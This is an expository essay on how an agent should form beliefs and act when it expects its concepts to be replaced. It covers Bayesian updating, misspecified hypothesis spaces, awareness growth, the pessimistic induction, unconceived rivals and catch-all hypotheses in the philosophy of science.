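# Reasoning and acting with concepts one expects to be replaced

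## Ontologies, hypotheses and the assumption that the truth is among them

An agent's ontology is the set of objects, properties and variables that the agent, whether a person or a machine, uses to describe the world and state its hypotheses. Ontologies change over time. No physicist in 1850 could wonder how many electrons a copper atom has, because nobody had the concept of an electron until late in that century. An agent that knows this history has reason to expect that it will give up some of its own concepts too, and that none of the hypotheses it can now state is exactly true. Philosophers, statisticians, economists and AI researchers have all asked how such an agent should form beliefs, learn and choose in the meantime, and what happens to its goals when it drops the concepts they were stated in. Most of them start from the Bayesian model of a rational believer, even if only to show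 where it fails.

### Credence and conditionalisation

A credence is a degree of belief, written as a probability between 0 and 1. A Bayesian agent spreads its credence over a hypothesis space, the set of hypotheses it considers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the two core norms. The first is that the possibilities must exclude one another and together cover everything that could be the case, and the credences in them must sum to 1. The second, conditionalisation, is that when evidence comes in, the agent sets its credence in every possibility incompatible with the evidence to zero, then scales up the rest by a common factor until they sum to 1 again.

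The philosophers Steele and Stefánsson illustrate this in *Beyond Uncertainty* with a conservationist who cares only about getting rid of weeds and pests. She can release a moth that may eat the prickly pear, an invasive cactus, or keep uprooting the cactus by hand. Her credence that the moth would eat the cactus is 0.75 overall, 0.6 given a drought and 0.9 given no drought. Her credence in a drought is 0.5. These figures determine the rest of her credences about the drought and whether the moth would eat the cactus.

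| | Drought | No drought | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moth eats the cactus | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Moth does not eat it | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

Suppose she learns that a drought is coming. She strikes out the "no drought" column, which leaves 0.30 and 0.20, and doubles both so that they sum to 1. Her credence that the moth will eat the cactus falls to 0.6. Bayes' rule gets the same answer by asking how strongly each hypothesis predicted the evidence. If the moth is going to eat the cactus, the probability of drought is 0.30/0.75, or 0.4; if it is not, the probability is 0.20/0.25, or 0.8. So

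$$P(\text{eats} \mid \text{drought}) = \frac{0.4 \times 0.75}{0.4 \times 0.75 + 0.8 \times 0.25} = 0.6.$$

The denominator in Bayes' theorem sums over only the hypotheses an agent has listed. Her posterior credences in those hypotheses therefore add up to 1, and a hypothesis she never listed gets no credence, however well it would have predicted the evidence.

### Why the truth has to be on the list

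The usual reason for trusting this procedure over the long run is a convergence theorem. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proves a simple version for a countable list of distinct theories, with each observation drawn independently from the distribution that the true theory describes. If the true theory starts with any credence above zero, then with probability 1 the agent's credence in it tends to 1.

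The log of the odds for the truth against a given rival starts at a value set by the prior and rises with each observation, on average, by the KL divergence between the two, a measure of how badly the rival predicts data drawn from the truth. If a coin lands heads three times in four and the rival hypothesis is that it is fair, the divergence is about 0.19 bits per toss, so an agent that began with odds of a thousand to one against the truth will on average reach even odds after about 53 tosses. A low prior therefore only delays learning the truth, but a prior of exactly zero prevents it, because updating multiplies the prior and zero times anything is zero.

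Realizability is the assumption that the true hypothesis is in the hypothesis space. When it fails, the space is misspecified. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) defines the term the same way for a family of models. A misspecified agent keeps learning and may become very confident. In an example from *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), an agent considers only parameters A and B while the truth is C, and its beliefs converge to certainty of A, which has the smaller KL divergence from the truth. Similarly, if the agent's only hypotheses about the coin are "fair" and "heads nine times in ten", it becomes certain of nine in ten because that predicts the tosses slightly less badly.

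An agent's own calculations may not reveal that its hypotheses leave out the truth. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) illustrates this with Doob's theorem, a classical convergence result. An agent whose prior leaves out the truth still thinks the theorem applies to it, and gives probability zero to the data on which it would fail to converge. For such an agent, the truth must be "always already partially believed before it can become known". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bayesian Epistemology*, the philosopher Gordon Belot sees a sort of arrogance in convergence theorems of this kind, because they require an agent to be fully confident of an ability that it typically lacks.

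How much this assumption matters depends on what the agent uses its beliefs for. Bengio and colleagues want a guardrail that blocks an AI system's dangerous actions. Their method looks for a theory that is plausible given the data and pessimistic about harm, and uses that theory's estimate as an upper bound on the true risk. The bound requires the true theory to have positive prior weight. They note that without this, the convergence result still holds for the theories on the list that are closest to the truth in KL divergence. That helps more with prediction than with safety, because a theory can match most of the data well and still be wrong about the rare event one cares about. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, makes a similar distinction. Whatever the truth is, a Bayesian's total predictive loss exceeds that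 of any hypothesis on its list by at most a fixed amount set by that hypothesis's prior, such as three bits for a prior of one eighth. But its probabilities may be badly calibrated, and its conclusions about causes or about latent variables, the quantities a model posits without observing them, may be wrong.

*Embedded Agency* gives a reason to doubt that an agent can make its list of hypotheses long enough to include the truth. An agent inside the world is part of it, so an exact model of the world would have to include an exact model of the agent, which would take up all the room the agent has. In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski et al. prove a related result: an agent computed inside its environment is always constrained, and is equivalent to an agent facing an infinite set of states that it can observe only in part. Working statisticians reach the same conclusion from experience. *Philosophy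 and the practice of Bayesian statistics* allows that somebody might one day write down a model with every systematic influence in its correct form, but adds that its authors have seen nothing in social science that comes close.

### Four ways of not knowing

The conservationist's doubt about the drought is ordinary uncertainty. She has considered both possibilities, and conditionalisation determines what she should believe when she finds out which is true. Even if the forecast is unexpected, she already has the conditional credences she needs.

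With the moth, by contrast, she has not considered that it might eat native plants and become a pest itself. She could have stated this hypothesis, since she knows what a moth is and works on pests. Her omission might have done no harm. Steele and Stefánsson based the example on an Australian release of the 1920s, and that moth did wipe out the cactus. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) analyses a harmful omission, using the story of a governor in British India who paid a bounty for dead cobras. In the governor's model, the bounty makes people hunt snakes and the snakes disappear. The true model has one more variable, because people can also breed snakes to collect the money. On a scale where the snake population runs from 0 to 2, he expects 0 and gets 2. He expects a payoff of −1, which is better than the −2 of doing nothing, and gets −5. He needed no new concept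 to foresee this, since people already bred animals for money.

Early industrialists were worse placed. Steele and Stefánsson point out that a global greenhouse effect was well beyond the science available to them, so they could not have listed it as a hypothesis however careful they were. An agent in this position lacks the concept needed to state the hypothesis, and conditionalisation helps little even after the agent acquires it. In 1915 Einstein worked out that his new theory, general relativity, entails an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for at least fifty years. He became more confident in the theory and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he was right to. But he had made no new observation on which to conditionalise, and before he devised the theory he had no credence in it, not even a low one, that the orbit could have raised.

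Steele and Stefánsson use "limited awareness" for both overlooked hypotheses and missing concepts; economists mostly say "unawareness". They count an agent as aware of a possibility if it could take that possibility into account in the decision at hand, without more evidence or reflection. They think the line between absent-mindedness and missing concepts is far from sharp. For a single decision that seems right, since the governor and the industrialist both act as though the possibility did not exist. The difference matters more over a longer run, because a checklist or a sceptical colleague can often recover an overlooked hypothesis but can't be counted on to supply a missing concept. A new concept may also replace old ones, and an agent that stated its goal in the old ones then faces what AI researchers call an ontological crisis.

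The remaining predicament is knowing that one is missing something without knowing what, which economists call awareness of unawareness. Planners of solar radiation management, a proposed technique for limiting climate change, are in this position, because even its supporters admit that the effects of using it worldwide are beyond present science. A standard Bayesian agent is never in this position. Halpern and colleagues observe that the agent in their own basic model acts with certainty that the truth is among the models she entertains, even if surprises have already made her abandon her beliefs several times. To fix this, they give her a probability, for each action, that it will turn up something she cannot explain, and a single number for how much such a discovery would be worth. She still cannot describe what she would discover. Other writers add a catch-all, the hypothesis that none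 of the formulated hypotheses is true.

### Expansion and refinement

Suppose the conservationist sees a moth settle on a native plant and thinks of the missing possibility. This is awareness growth, in which someone comes to consider something she could not previously take into account. Its effect on her list depends on what she had been assuming.

If she had never asked whether the moth would do harm, her old possibility "the moth eats the cactus" left the matter open, and it now splits in two. This is refinement, in which a new distinction splits an old possibility. If she had instead assumed that the moth was harmless, every possibility on her old list was tacitly about a harmless moth, and a moth that becomes a pest contradicts all of them. This is expansion, which adds a possibility outside the old ones. Steele and Stefánsson mention both readings in a footnote.

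| | What may happen if she releases the moth |
|---|---|
| Before | It eats the cactus; it does not |
| After refinement | It eats the cactus and becomes a pest; it eats the cactus and does not become a pest; it leaves the cactus and becomes a pest; it does neither |
| After expansion | It eats the cactus (harmlessly); it does not (harmlessly); it becomes a pest |

Refinement and expansion differ in their arithmetic. In refinement, she can divide her 0.75 between the two new versions of "eats the cactus" and still have 0.75 in total. In expansion, the old credences already sum to 1, so any credence she gives the new hypothesis must be taken from them. Whether refinement should leave the old totals alone is a further question, and Steele and Stefánsson think awareness growth can upset them badly. The classification is also awkward because it depends on a tacit assumption, and she may be unable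 to tell afterwards whether she had been assuming the moth was harmless or just not thinking about it.

Guerdjikova, Piermont and Quiggin (2026), in *Do You Know What I Mean?*, give an example that separates refinement from expansion more clearly. They model an agent's language as the set of statements it can make and the logical relations it sees among them, which is about as close as this literature comes to a formal account of an ontology. One trader talks about the oil price in steps of 10 dollars and another in steps of 100 yuan, worth 15 dollars. When the second says "between 500 and 700 yuan", meaning 75 to 105 dollars, the first has no equivalent statement. The nearest he can get is 80 to 100 dollars, which is too narrow, or 70 to 110, which is too wide. He lacks distinctions that a finer scale would add, so he needs a refinement. Now suppose the second trader also knows that the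 price can go below zero, as it briefly did early in the Covid pandemic. The first trader considers a negative price a contradiction, and even his vaguest statement doesn't include it, so he needs an expansion.

Artificial agents face the same problem in a simpler form. *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (2025) considers an agent that learns by trial and error to control a spacecraft. Its value functions, which estimate how good each state is, cover only the states it is aware of, and at first these are all on its home planet. An action that looks good on those estimates may take it off the planet, into states for which it has no estimates. It must then extend its value functions to those states before it can improve them.

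In that framework, an agent that becomes aware of a state stays aware of it. Steele and Stefánsson likewise model only growth in awareness, though they acknowledge that dropping a concept can be part of learning, as when a believer in homeopathy finds that it has no physical effect and strikes it off the list of treatments. Replacing one ontology with another therefore also involves giving concepts up, which has had much less formal attention than expansion and refinement.

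### Predicting a change one cannot describe

If the conservationist expects to hear tomorrow whether the drought is coming, she can write down today what she will then believe, which is 0.6 if it is coming and 0.9 if it is not. She can also check that the average of the two, weighted by her credence in each forecast, is the 0.75 she holds now. She cannot write down future beliefs that use a concept she does not have, because anyone who could state next century's theory today would already have it. Karl Popper argued that no scientific predictor, human or otherwise, can predict its own future results. He concluded, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* summarizes it, that no society can scientifically predict its own future states of knowledge.

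But people do learn when to expect this sort of surprise. A conservationist who knows how other introduced species turned out in Australia has good reason to think that releasing a new one will teach her something that isn't in her tables. Steele and Stefánsson's book starts from the tension between being surprised by awareness growth and being able to expect it. An agent can forecast that its concepts will change, and may have a fair idea of where change is likely, but it can't forecast what the new concepts will be.

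## What the history of science says about how concepts get replaced

Most of the evidence that today's concepts will be replaced comes from concepts scientists have already dropped. The argument is old. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science*, Leo Tolstoy predicted in 1893 that later generations would see some of the science of his day much as his own saw medieval scholasticism. Philosophers now mostly use this history to argue about scientific realism, the view that successful theories are at least roughly true and that the things they posit exist. An agent deciding how much to rely on a concept can use the same evidence to estimate how likely the concept is to be replaced, and how much of what the agent knows would still hold afterward.

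### The pessimistic induction

Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, listed twelve theories that were once successful but whose central terms, as far as anyone can now tell, refer to nothing. They are the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the humoral theory of medicine, the effluvial theory of static electricity, the geology of a universal flood, phlogiston, caloric, the vibratory theory of heat, vital forces in physiology, the electromagnetic ether, the optical ether, circular inertia and spontaneous generation. He guessed that for every successful past theory whose terms do refer, one could find half a dozen like these. Philosophers usually turn the list into an argument, the pessimistic induction:

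1. Many past theories were successful for a long time.
2. The central terms of most of those theories referred to nothing.
3. Present theories are not different enough from past ones to escape the same fate.
4. So the central terms of many present theories probably refer to nothing either.

Laudan's own target was narrower: the realist view that a theory's success is good evidence that its central terms refer to real things. His best counterexamples are the ethers. The physicist Augustin Fresnel's ether theory of light predicted a bright spot at the centre of a round disc's shadow, which was later observed. James Clerk Maxwell thought the ether was better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in natural philosophy. Atomic theory, meanwhile, was doing badly, so someone who ranked concepts by their success in 1840 would have kept the ether and dropped the atom.

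The philosopher Peter Lewis objects that a list like this can't show that success is a bad test of truth, because true theories may have been rare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example. Suppose that one theory in 50 is true, that every true theory succeeds, and that 5% of false ones do too. Out of 1,000 theories, 20 true ones and 49 false ones succeed, so a successful theory has only a 29% chance of being true, even though the test rules out 95% of the false ones. Lewis is right about the test, but an agent deciding whether to trust a successful theory can still give it only a 29% chance of being true, unless the agent has some reason to think that true theories are more common now or that the tests are stricter.

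Fahrbach (2011), in *How the growth of science ends theory change*, argues that the record before 1950, from which all of Laudan's examples come, is a poor sample of scientific work. At least 80% of all scientific work has been done since then, and he claims that practically all of the most successful theories have been stable over that period. If the total doubles every 20 years, it grows eightfold between 1950 and 2010, so seven eighths of the work dates from those 60 years.

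Brad Wray replies that the same arithmetic works at any date. A physicist in 1890 could have said that most of science had happened since 1830 and that its best theories were holding up, yet within a few decades physicists had abandoned the ether. Wray also applies the argument to 1950. This seems less convincing, since relativity and quantum mechanics both predate 1950 and physicists still use them. More papers also may not mean more testing. Physics World describes a study that found human knowledge growing linearly, with each advance taking more papers than it used to. If so, theories have been tested less since 1950 than the paper count suggests.

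A better reply is based on the quality of the tests. Gerald Doppelt argues that the best present theories have passed tests their predecessors could not have faced, because nobody then knew of the phenomena. Michael Devitt argues that scientists have become better at finding out about things they can't observe. A pessimist can answer that every generation raised the standard and still lost its theories. But the evidence for general relativity is far better than the evidence for crystalline spheres ever was, and it would be odd to give the two the same chance of being overthrown. An agent does better to use the historical record as a starting point and then adjust for the evidence behind the particular theory.

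### Rivals nobody has thought of

Tests can only choose among theories that somebody has proposed. The philosopher Kyle Stanford builds a second argument on this, and it is the realizability problem again with scientists in place of a Bayesian agent. He set it out in *Refusing the Devil's Bargain* (2001) and filled in the history in his book *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). It runs roughly as follows:

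1. Scientists often accept a theory because it explains the evidence better than the rivals they have considered.
2. That is reliable only if they have considered all the serious rivals.
3. Scientists have repeatedly failed to think of rivals that the evidence of the time supported equally well and that later scientists adopted.
4. Scientists today are no better at thinking of every rival.
5. So the best present theories probably have serious rivals that nobody has thought of.

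One of his cases is pangenesis, Charles Darwin's theory of heredity. Darwin supposed that every cell in the body throws off tiny particles, which he called gemmules. They circulate, multiply by dividing, gather in the reproductive cells, and direct growth in the offspring. According to the theory, children resemble their parents because they receive their parents' gemmules, and traits can skip generations because gemmules can lie dormant. The theory also explained how an animal can regrow a lost limb and how offspring could inherit characteristics that a parent had acquired during its life, which Darwin believed they did. He called the theory provisional in public, but his letters show that he was sure of it.

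In Darwin's theory of pangenesis, the parent's body causes the child's body through gemmules. Darwin missed the possibility that both bodies have a common cause in hereditary material that parent and child share, which is roughly the modern view and would have explained the family resemblances just as well. He did not see how strong this explanation was even when his cousin Francis Galton put a version of it to him. Galton had transfused blood between rabbits to look for circulating gemmules and found no sign of them. He then proposed that a fertilised egg contains a stock of hereditary elements, a few of which develop into the body while the rest stay latent and can pass to the next generation.

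Novick and Scholl, in *Presume It Not*, accept this account of Darwin but deny that it describes biologists in general. The critic George Henry Lewes granted that pangenesis explained the facts better than any earlier attempt, but he still did not believe it because there was no other evidence that gemmules existed. The Italian botanist Federico Delpino made the same complaint. Both wanted evidence, apart from how much gemmules would explain, that they exist and can do what Darwin said they do. Genes later met that standard. Breeding experiments showed that differences in the germ cells cause hereditary differences, geneticists traced those differences to the chromosomes, and biochemists then showed that nucleic acids transmit heritable traits. If biologists hold their theories to this standard, Stanford's argument threatens fewer of those theories than he supposes. Novick and Scholl claim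 this only for biology, but an agent can apply the same check in any field by asking whether it has any reason to believe a thing exists besides what the thing would explain.

Stanford's fourth premise is also disputed. Peter Godfrey-Smith argues that even if individual scientists are no more imaginative than Darwin, today's larger and better connected communities may be better at covering the possibilities. Stanford (2015), in *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science*, thinks the opposite, because gentleman amateurs could pursue any idea they liked, whereas professionals need colleagues to approve their grants. He cites an experiment in which referees rated a manuscript's methods more highly when its conclusions suited their own theoretical views, and another in which reviewers preferred fictitious studies of conventional treatments to equally well supported studies of unorthodox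 ones. These experiments show that reviewers favour what they already believe, but it is much harder to say how many good theories science loses as a result, so the premise remains plausible but unproved.

### When failing to find a rival is evidence

Scientists sometimes argue in the other direction, that a theory is probably right because people have looked hard for an alternative and found none. From the 1980s, long before an experiment found the Higgs particle in 2012, particle physicists reasoned this way about the Higgs mechanism, which explains how elementary particles get their mass. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, ask whether a Bayesian may reason this way. A theory about particles doesn't predict whether physicists will think of another theory, so their failure to find one can't support it directly.

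Dawid and colleagues connect the two through the number of alternatives that exist, whether or not anybody has thought of them. Call this number $Y$. Let $F$ be the fact that nobody has found an alternative, and $T$ the claim that the theory is empirically adequate, meaning that it fits all past and future observations. The fewer alternatives there are, the likelier it is that a search fails, so $F$ shifts credence towards small values of $Y$. And the fewer alternatives there are, the likelier it is that the theory scientists already have is the adequate one. If $F$ bears on $T$ only through $Y$, then

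$$P(T \mid F) = \sum_k P(T \mid Y=k)\,P(Y=k \mid F),$$

and moving weight towards small $k$ raises the total. The result needs only weak assumptions, and it holds even for an agent who thinks there may be infinitely many alternatives, as long as she isn't certain of it.

How far the total rises is another matter, because a search can also fail when the problem is hard. Suppose the probabilities that nobody finds an alternative are these:

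| | Easy problem | Hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| Few alternatives | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Many alternatives | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Suppose also that the theory has a 0.5 chance of being adequate if there are few alternatives and a 0.1 chance if there are many, and that the agent starts with even odds on few or many and on easy or hard. When the search fails, her credence that there are few alternatives rises from 0.5 to 0.625, which raises her credence in the theory from 0.30 to 0.35. But the failure is mostly evidence that the problem is hard, and her credence in that rises from 0.5 to 0.71. If she had known from the start that the problem was easy, the same failure would have raised her credence in the theory to 0.44.

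Dawid and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They also assume that the problem's difficulty doesn't depend on how many alternatives there are, though *A note on "The no alternatives argument"* (2014) proves a more general version of the argument without that assumption. Tushar Menon argues that the effect is significant only for an agent with contrived priors. *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* replies that the necessary priors are reasonable in a field with a record of success.

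Dellsén, in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, isolates the number on which most of this turns. Let $a$ be the prior probability that a theory has no serious rivals, and $q$ the probability that scientists would have found a rival if one existed. After a search that finds none, the probability that there are none is

$$\frac{1}{1 + (1-q)\left(\frac{1}{a} - 1\right)}.$$

If $a$ is 0.2 and $q$ is 0.9, the failed search raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.71. If $q$ is 0.1, the probability rises only to 0.22. Stanford's historical cases are in effect evidence that $q$ has often been low. Dellsén answers that $q$ varies with how long scientists have accepted the theory and with how their community works, so the induction from Darwin's day doesn't apply to every theory. An agent can estimate $q$ for its own field, which makes the dispute more tractable than it first looks.

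Even a strong no-alternatives argument gives little reason to expect a theory's concepts to last, though. If two theories make the same predictions, Dawid and colleagues count them as one. On their scheme, the Copenhagen and de Broglie–Bohm versions of quantum mechanics are the same theory, although particles always have definite positions only in the second. An agent could therefore use the argument to become confident in a theory's predictions and learn nothing about whether the theory's ontology will last.

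### What carries over

*Conceiving the Inconceivable* (Buonocore, Margoni and Pero, 2023) surveys several critics of Stanford who doubt that his induction is as new as he says. One reason is that an unconceived rival is alarming only if it is radically different. If new theories keep most of what was in the old ones, an agent whose theory is replaced loses little.

Thomas Kuhn gave the best-known reason to expect large losses. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) he argued that the theories on either side of a scientific revolution are incommensurable, a term from geometry for lengths with no common measure. Their supporters disagree about which problems matter and what would solve them, and they use the same words with different meanings. In later work he emphasised that they sort the world into kinds that only partly overlap. Ptolemaic astronomers, for example, counted the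 Sun and the Moon as planets but not the Earth, while Copernicans did the reverse. A Copernican can list the bodies that the old word covered, but that list is not a kind in Copernican astronomy and plays no part in its laws. Neither refinement nor expansion alone describes this change. Kuhn thought the theories could still be compared, since a historian can learn both vocabularies.

Laudan makes a related point without relying on meanings. Physicists often say that an old theory is a limiting case of the new one, as Newton's mechanics is of Einstein's at low speeds. Strictly, this requires the new theory to give nearly the same value, under suitable conditions, to every quantity in the old one. Relativity has no ether, so it gives no value to the ether's density. The old laws about the ether therefore can't be limiting cases of relativity, although some of the old laws of motion are.

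Equations often do better than the things they were supposed to describe. Fresnel worked out how much light a surface such as glass reflects. For light that vibrates at right angles to the plane of the incoming and reflected rays, the size of the reflected wave relative to the incoming one is

$$\frac{\sin(i-r)}{\sin(i+r)},$$

where $i$ and $r$ are the angles that the ray makes with the perpendicular outside and inside the glass. Light that meets ordinary glass at 45° continues at about 28°, which gives a ratio of 0.30, so about 9% of the energy reflects. Fresnel thought the size of the wave was how far the ether moved. In Maxwell's theory, as physicists now understand it, it is the strength of an electric field. The equation is the same in both. Henri Poincaré used this example in 1900 to argue that science discovers relations between things and never the things themselves, and in 1989 John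 Worrall revived the idea as structural realism, the view that what theories get right, and pass on, is the mathematical structure of the world.

The mathematician Max Newman raised the main objection in 1928. To say exactly what a theory's structure is, some structural realists replace each of its theoretical terms with "there is something that". Newman showed that if the observations fit and there are enough objects in the world, some set of relations among them will always satisfy the resulting statement. Saying that the world has this structure then adds almost nothing to saying that the predictions are right. This is a serious problem for a philosophical account of what scientists know, but it matters less to an agent that wants to know which of its results it will still be able to use, since Fresnel's ratio kept working whether or not the objection succeeds. A bigger limitation for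 the agent is that optics is an unusually favourable case, since other replaced theories, such as pangenesis, had no equations to pass on.

Newton's word "mass" seems to lose its reference in relativity, because it could refer to either of two quantities. Rest mass does not depend on how fast a body moves, while relativistic mass grows with speed and is 1.25 times the rest mass at 60% of the speed of light. Hartry Field argued in 1973 that Newton's word partially denoted both. On his account, a sentence containing the word is true if it is true on both readings, false if it is false on both, and otherwise has no definite truth value. "Accelerating a body takes more force if its mass is greater" is true on both. "Momentum is mass times velocity" is true only of relativistic mass, and "mass does not depend on speed" is true only of rest mass. Newton believed both of these statements, and their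 conjunction is false on either reading.

Physicists refined the concept of mass by splitting it into relativistic mass and rest mass. The old concept worked so well because the two differ by only about five parts in a billion at the speed at which the Earth orbits the Sun, so nobody before the late nineteenth century had much reason to separate them. An agent whose concept splits like this can keep most of its old beliefs and has to reconsider only those that depend on the difference, although if one of its goals is stated in terms of "mass", it may need to decide which quantity was meant. The concept of the ether can't be refined this way, because on the usual view the word didn't denote anything, even partially.

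It would help to know in advance which parts of a theory will carry over. Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos argue that the parts that produced a theory's successes tend to survive, while the idle parts are dropped. Stanford (2003) calls this a Pyrrhic victory for realism. He worries that philosophers use the present theory to identify the productive parts, which guarantees that they pick the parts it kept. Psillos replies that scientists can identify them beforehand. Einstein knew that Newton's law of attraction accounted for 531 arcseconds per century of the shift in Mercury's orbit, and he set out to recover that law before he had a theory that did so.

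Peter Vickers offers a rule that needs less hindsight, which is to commit only to the weakest assumption that still yields each successful prediction. A user of the caloric theory who followed this rule would have kept the claims about how heat behaves and suspended judgement on whether heat is a substance. But Dana Tulodziecki has argued that the rule can't handle the nineteenth-century miasma theory of disease, and Florian Boge has offered other counterexamples from nuclear physics.

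### The odds for a single concept

Estimates in this literature differ. Laudan guessed that successful theories whose central terms refer to nothing outnumber those whose terms do refer by six to one, which would be about 86% of successful theories, but he chose his examples to make a point. Moti Mizrahi collected 124 theories and drew 40 at random. Scientists had abandoned 15% of those 40, were still debating 12% and accepted 72%. His sample is fairer, but it shows only what scientists accept now, and in 1850 they would have accepted the ether.

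Much of the disagreement disappears once the agent specifies a time period. William Newton-Smith, himself a realist, thought the historical record supported the view that any theory will be found false within about 200 years. If a fundamental concept has a 95% chance of being replaced in that time, and the risk is constant, its chance of being replaced in any given decade is about 14%. An agent could reasonably rely on such a concept in a ten-year project but would be foolish to build it into a 200-year plan. These figures are rough, and how much credence to reserve for unformulated hypotheses is a separate calculation, but they are a better starting point than either 86% or zero.

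From there the agent can adjust for the kind of concept. The philosopher Mary Hesse thought that a theory's answer to what the world is ultimately made of was the part most subject to radical change, so the agent should give concepts of that sort worse than average odds of surviving. It should also lower the odds for anything it believes in only because it would explain something, as Darwin believed in gemmules. It should raise them for a cause that several independent methods have detected, and raise them further for a numerical relation within the range where people have measured it. Outside that range, a relation can fail as badly as any concept. For example, "momentum is rest mass times velocity" is off by five parts in a billion for the Earth at its orbital speed, but by a fifth for a particle at 60% of the speed of light.

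## Setting credence aside for hypotheses nobody has formulated

If an agent's credences in its listed hypotheses already sum to 1, it has none left for the possibility that they are all false. The usual remedy is to add that possibility as a catch-all hypothesis and move some credence to it from the others. It is hard to say how much to move, and harder to say how new evidence should change that credence.

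### Shimony's tempered personalism

The physicist and philosopher Abner Shimony named the catch-all in a 1970 essay, "Scientific Inference". Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, trace the idea further back, to the statistician Leonard Savage among others. Shimony wanted to repair personalism, the view that a probability is one person's degree of belief and that people may start from any credences that obey the probability axioms. The philosopher Wesley Salmon points out in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science* that this view allows a scientist to give a hypothesis a tiny prior because she has a hangover or dislikes its author's politics.

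Shimony's "tempered" personalism adds the condition that anyone's prior for a seriously proposed hypothesis must be high enough that the hypothesis could be accepted by the end of the investigation. The philosopher Paul Teller objected that Shimony had never properly explained "seriously proposed". Shimony answered in *Vindication* that most researchers already use a vague but powerful criterion, by which a proposal is serious if it comes from circumstances that have favoured good guesses in the past. He preferred to apply this criterion broadly, without asking for credentials.

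Seriously proposed hypotheses may all be false. According to Salmon, Shimony thought experience had shown science to be difficult and frustrating, so the listed hypotheses should have fairly low priors and the catch-all, the hypothesis that none of them is true, a fairly high one. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016) note in *New Theory about Old Evidence* that he still would not give the catch-all a number. He wanted scientists to calculate only within a "local" universe of discourse, defined separately for each investigation. He had a good reason to be wary of the calculation, though it seems odd to call a prior fairly high and then refuse to use it.

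### A hypothesis that makes no definite prediction

Bayes' rule needs the probability of the evidence on every hypothesis, and the catch-all doesn't supply one. Suppose an agent gives $H_1$ a credence of 0.5, $H_2$ 0.3 and the catch-all $C$ 0.2. An experiment then yields a result $E$ that has probability 0.01 on $H_1$ and 0.02 on $H_2$. If $x$ is its probability on the catch-all, then

$$P(C \mid E) = \frac{0.2x}{0.005 + 0.006 + 0.2x}.$$

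Everything now depends on $x$:

| $x$ | $H_1$ | $H_2$ | Catch-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.95 |

In principle, $x$ is the average probability of the result across the unformulated hypotheses, with each hypothesis weighted by how likely it would be if the catch-all were true. Salmon observes that some of these hypotheses make the result certain and others rule it out, so knowing that such hypotheses exist doesn't help the agent estimate the average. He thinks that estimating $x$ would require guessing the future history of science.

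Even a small reserve isn't safe to ignore. If the catch-all has a prior of only 0.01, and $H_1$ and $H_2$ share the rest in the same proportion as before, the catch-all's posterior can reach 0.42.

The agent can say that the catch-all gains credence whenever $x$ is above 0.01375, the average probability that the two listed theories gave the result. This threshold is low when every listed theory gave the result a low probability. Salmon gives an example from optics. David Brewster, a Scottish physicist who still held to the particle theory of light in the 1830s, had found that some gases remove very precise colours from sunlight but let through colours that are only slightly different. Neither the particle theory nor the wave theory could explain this. Salmon says that, with hindsight, the catch-all was looking very strong, and such spectral lines later played a major part in the overthrow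 of classical physics. Brewster took them as a difficulty for the wave theory.

### Comparing only the listed theories

Salmon's own solution is to drop the catch-all. The denominator of Bayes' rule is the same for every hypothesis, so it cancels when the agent divides one posterior by another:

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)} = \frac{0.5}{0.3} \times \frac{0.01}{0.02} = \frac{5}{6}.$$

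The agent used to prefer $H_1$ and should now slightly prefer $H_2$, whatever $x$ is. Salmon thinks this suits mature sciences, because he agrees with Kuhn that scientists don't abandon a theory until they have a rival to replace it.

An example from Wenmackers and Romeijn shows the drawback, although they use it for another purpose. A food inspector assumes that each dish from a careful kitchen has a 1% chance of carrying salmonella, and each dish from a careless kitchen a 20% chance. She tests five dishes and all are positive. This has a probability of one in ten billion if the kitchen is careful and about 1 in 3,000 if it is careless, so the results favour "careless" by more than three million to one. She then thinks of another possibility, that the test strips are contaminated.

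Suppose the inspector had started with 1% on "something else" and split the remainder evenly between careful and careless. If "something else" had a one in ten chance of producing five positives, its posterior would be 86%. The ratio of three million to one between the other two hypotheses would still be correct, but it would be a very poor reason to close the restaurant. Salmon acknowledges that his formula only ranks theories against each other and doesn't evaluate any of them individually. That may be enough for a physicist choosing what to work on, but the inspector needs to know how far to trust the better of her two hypotheses.

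### Leaving the likelihood open

Wenmackers and Romeijn offer a version of Bayesianism that keeps the catch-all in the equations but writes its prior and its likelihood as symbols with no numerical value. Ratios between listed hypotheses come out as numbers, as they do for Salmon, while every absolute probability contains an unknown. (They also have a rule for what happens when somebody formulates a new hypothesis, which belongs with the question of how to redistribute credence.)

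Sterkenburg and de Heide find it unclear what the symbols mean. If the reserve has a definite value that the agent doesn't know, say 0.2, then the credences given to all the theories still to come must fit within that 0.2. If it has no definite value, nothing limits how much credence a new theory can receive. A drawback of a definite reserve, as the philosopher John Earman pointed out, is that each new theory uses some of it up, so later theories start with lower and lower credence. If each new theory receives half of what is left of 0.2, the fifth starts at about 0.006.

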